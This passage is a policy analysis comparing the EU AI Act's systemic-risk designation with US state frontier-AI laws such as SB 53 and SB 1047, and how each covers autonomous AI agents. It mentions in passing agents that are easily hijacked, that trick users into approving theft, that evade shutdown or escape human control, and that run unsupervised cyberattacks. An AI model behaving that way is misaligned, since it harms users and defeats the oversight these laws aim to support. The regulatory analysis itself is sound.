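If the large developer removes the approval step, the approval agent's legal status stays the same everywhere. But in the states, more of the agent's conduct could fall under the autonomous-conduct clause, and in the EU, the developer would have to consider the weaker oversight in its risk assessment.

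Designation applies to a model, while an agent is an AI system, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. The Commission would therefore have to work out how much of the small agent's independence comes from its model.

### Models that a compute threshold misses

The main argument for an autonomy trigger is that training compute measures a model's risk only roughly. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) reports concerns about whether compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, measure of that risk.

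*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Models like this do better with more time to work on a request, and that extra compute doesn't count toward the training total. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, each below the 10^26 threshold.

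However, they concede that the most powerful models of the following few years would probably exceed any threshold set at the time, so the gap mostly concerns smaller models.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar point about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models were below California's threshold but were far easier to hijack in US government tests than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An easily hijacked agent is dangerous if nobody is watching it. But the EU's trigger wouldn't necessarily cover such a model, because the Commission has to show that a model is equivalent to the leading ones, and being easy to hijack isn't evidence of that.

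The trigger also can't apply to a model that isn't general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, could make four of the seven steps toward a biological attack easier. They want the EU's systemic-risk rules to cover it, but they conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it, mainly because the Commission's guidelines focus on models that generate language.

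Their compute figure may also be too high, which would favour their argument. They give about 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which anyone can download. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes less than 10^22 operations, so the figure probably belongs to a larger version. If so, the smallest version is also below the 10^23 operations that the guidelines use as a sign of a general-purpose model. A highly specialised agent could escape designation in the same way.

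An autonomy trigger applies before anyone is hurt, as supporters can point out, but the state laws also require large developers to assess catastrophic risks before any harm occurs. A compute threshold can apply even before a model exists, while the Commission can judge a model's autonomy only once there is something to test. The autonomy trigger therefore comes earlier only for models like the small agent, which the state laws do not cover.

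### Discretion, uncertainty and an unused power

A company can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model, because Annex XIII gives its criteria no weights and sets no minimum level of autonomy. But the Commission must justify its decision, and the company can challenge it in court. A fixed minimum would also go out of date quickly, because the length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a minimum set at their level in January would be about a tenth of their level a year later.

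*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that to fall under the systemic-risk rules, a model must present systemic risk, as the Act defines it, as well as have high-impact capabilities. That would narrow the Commission's discretion. Recital 111 weighs against this reading because it treats a model with those capabilities as presenting systemic risk. But if a court accepted the stricter reading, autonomy would become more useful to the Commission, as evidence of risk as well as of capability.

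Providers also face uncertainty. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds it unclear what, besides a model's number of parameters and business users, would lead the Commission to conclude that it has high-impact capabilities. The parameter criterion is unclear too, since the annex gives no figure for it. In the US, the think tank ITIF objected to an early version of SB 1047 because developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it. Its *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) points out that experts are unsure even what existing systems can do.

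The EU has mostly avoided that problem. A provider below the compute threshold can wait for the Commission to designate its model, so it doesn't have to predict anything. But it can't promise its investors that the rules will never apply. Designation could also come too late to help much if the provider has already released the model for download.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious objection. If a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties or disclose them. They also argue that such properties are hard to define and may be impossible to determine during training.

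This objection is weaker against the EU's rules than it would be against a law that relied on autonomy alone. The leading developers' models already exceed the compute threshold, so these developers can't avoid the rules by testing less. A small developer might want to hide how well its agent works, but good test scores help it sell the agent. It has a much stronger reason to avoid testing for behaviour that customers don't want, such as evading shutdown.

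A trigger like this has no effect unless a regulator uses it. The Commission is not known to have designated any model so far, although in May Qureshi and colleagues called designation the easiest short-term remedy for ESM3. It made sense to start with models whose status was clear, but until the Commission designates a model, the lack of precedent adds to companies' uncertainty.

### What the states gain from a simple scope

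Each developer knows before training whether the state laws will apply. The laws will cover the large developer but not the small agent's developer, whatever their models turn out to do, and neither developer has to argue with an official about what autonomy means.

Compute can be hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. It is also unclear how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether a model is covered. These problems matter mainly near the threshold, since a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations will usually be over it on any reasonable count.

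The scope is also clearer to developers than to the public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a database that in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list almost certainly leaves out newer models whose developers haven't published their compute.

The other advantage is that developers have less to lose from studying dangerous behaviour. If the large developer finds that its approval agent can trick users into approving a theft, the model's legal status doesn't change, and the developer's framework must already explain how it assesses such risks. This answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging research and fits their view that regulation's main task, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

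Developers still have an incentive not to look for problems, because a bad result may require expensive safeguards under their own frameworks. The law also can't ensure that they study the right risks, and so far they have tested much more for models escaping human control than for models committing crimes without human supervision.

### What the harm element leaves out

The small agent is the clearest gap. California's legislature accepted this gap to spare smaller companies, and the state's yearly review of the compute threshold is unlikely to close it. Covering the small agent would require dividing the threshold by more than 25, which would also cover many ordinary chatbots. The agent's developer would still be well below the revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

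Critics also often object to the damage threshold. When SB 1047 set it at $500 million, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the figure remarkably high and very hard to assess in early tests. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the institute wanted to remove the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Today's threshold is $1 billion.

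This objection has a good answer for frameworks, because the developer doesn't have to predict an exact loss. If its agent can break into well-defended companies without help, the developer can reasonably foresee that some break-in might cost more than $1 billion. The threshold is a bigger problem for incident reporting, where an attack must actually cause that much damage to be reportable. The EU's Code of Practice has no such minimum for a serious cybersecurity breach, which CSIS lists as reportable within five days.

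The definition quoted in the California State Assembly committee's analysis requires both a specified level of casualties or damage and a specified kind of model behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum lists these as if any one of them were enough. On that reading, every unsupervised cyberattack by a frontier model would meet the definition.

The autonomous-conduct clause also probably excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a criminal carefully directs the approval agent. The criminal can be punished if the police find them, but SB 53 is meant to inform the state about what AI models can do, and the model's part in the attack is just as informative whether or not a person directs it.

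A better reply is that some companies, such as OpenAI, already cover human-directed attacks in their frameworks. But OpenAI chose to include them and could later remove them. The legislature could fix this by reusing the wording of the July 2025 version of SB 53, which covered cyberattacks no matter who directed them.

The clause may encourage developers to add approval steps, which help them argue that a person was in charge. This would be welcome if people read what they approve, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests they often don't.

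### Proposals that combine the two

SB 1047 came closest to a combined design. Its March 2024 version would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform as well as those on common benchmarks, so that powerful models would still be covered as training became more efficient.

That second test originally compared a model with one trained on 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date fixed the standard, so more and more small models would have met it as training methods improved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the date was a drafting leftover and that the bill's author, Senator Wiener, had agreed to delete it. Without the date, the standard would probably have risen with the technology, as the EU's comparison with the most advanced models does.

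The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that nobody could tell what the test meant in practice. The committee partly agreed, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common. Wiener promised to make the test clearer, but the test had been removed by June. It wouldn't have covered the small agent anyway, because the benchmarks measured general performance. A version that covered it would need a benchmark for agents and someone with the authority to choose that benchmark.

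An early version of SB 53 took a more cautious approach. It required the Attorney General to send the legislature a report with a proposal if the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this to the EU's power to designate models and recommends that other states consider it. The comparison is generous, since the Attorney General could only have recommended a change, and extending the law to those developers would have required a new statute. The provision would still have made one official responsible for watching for a model like the small agent.

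Other proposals base their scope on spending. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which is still a bill, would apply to a developer that has spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing for its models in the past year. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training the small agent costs about $5.6 million. That is just over the $5 million threshold, but the agent's developer, with $60 million in revenue, would almost certainly not meet the $100 million one.

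Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the scope on the company alone. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This would cover a small agent from a large company, which the state laws miss, and the way the company runs many models together. It would not cover a small agent from a small company, a trade-off they accept because it protects start-ups and reserves the government's limited expertise for the largest developers.

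*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting autonomy directly. A developer would tell a regulator which actions its agent can take, how many it can take in a row before a person must step in, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator could then allow slightly longer sequences. Compute would remain part of the regulation, but small agents would need permission too.

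If a regulator allowed one more action after each month of safe use, an agent would need 25 years to reach 300 actions, which today's agents can take in an afternoon. Osogami intends to slow agents down, but probably not by that much. The paper also leaves open which actions to count and how to treat several agents working together. And the count restarts even if a person clicks "approve" without reading the request.

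A state could cover the small agent with the least disruption by keeping the compute threshold and letting an agency add individual models after a public test of agents. It could also require reports of unsupervised cyberattacks by those models, regardless of the loss they cause. This would bring back some of the discretion that the states have avoided, but only for a few models, and the companies would know which test the agency used.

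### Where the two designs already meet

The large developer's paperwork is becoming much the same in the EU and US states. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them require four things: a safety framework, its at least partial publication, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks. SB 53 was the first state bill in the comparison to include loss of control, and the final New York and Illinois laws later included it too. The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to assess loss of control, so the developer of the approval agent can publish one document for both regimes, as OpenAI does.

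Many of the same people worked on both the European and American efforts, and CSIS doesn't think the Americans simply copied the EU. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the report that California commissioned after the SB 1047 veto. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's group on reducing technical risks. A discussion draft released in Congress in June 2026 had the same core requirements and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

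The EU requires more than the states do, though the documents may look alike. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the Code requires measurable risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk, whereas a state framework mainly has to describe the developer's approach. It also criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to put these tiers into practice. A company could therefore set a precise threshold for loss of control that has little to do with how its agents behave.

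Both regimes also depend on choices that companies make. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that safety testing involves decisions about what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop, and that companies don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public classification that would reveal the choices without dictating them. For an agent, this might show whether the developer tested it for ten steps or a thousand, and whether anyone approved those steps. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.
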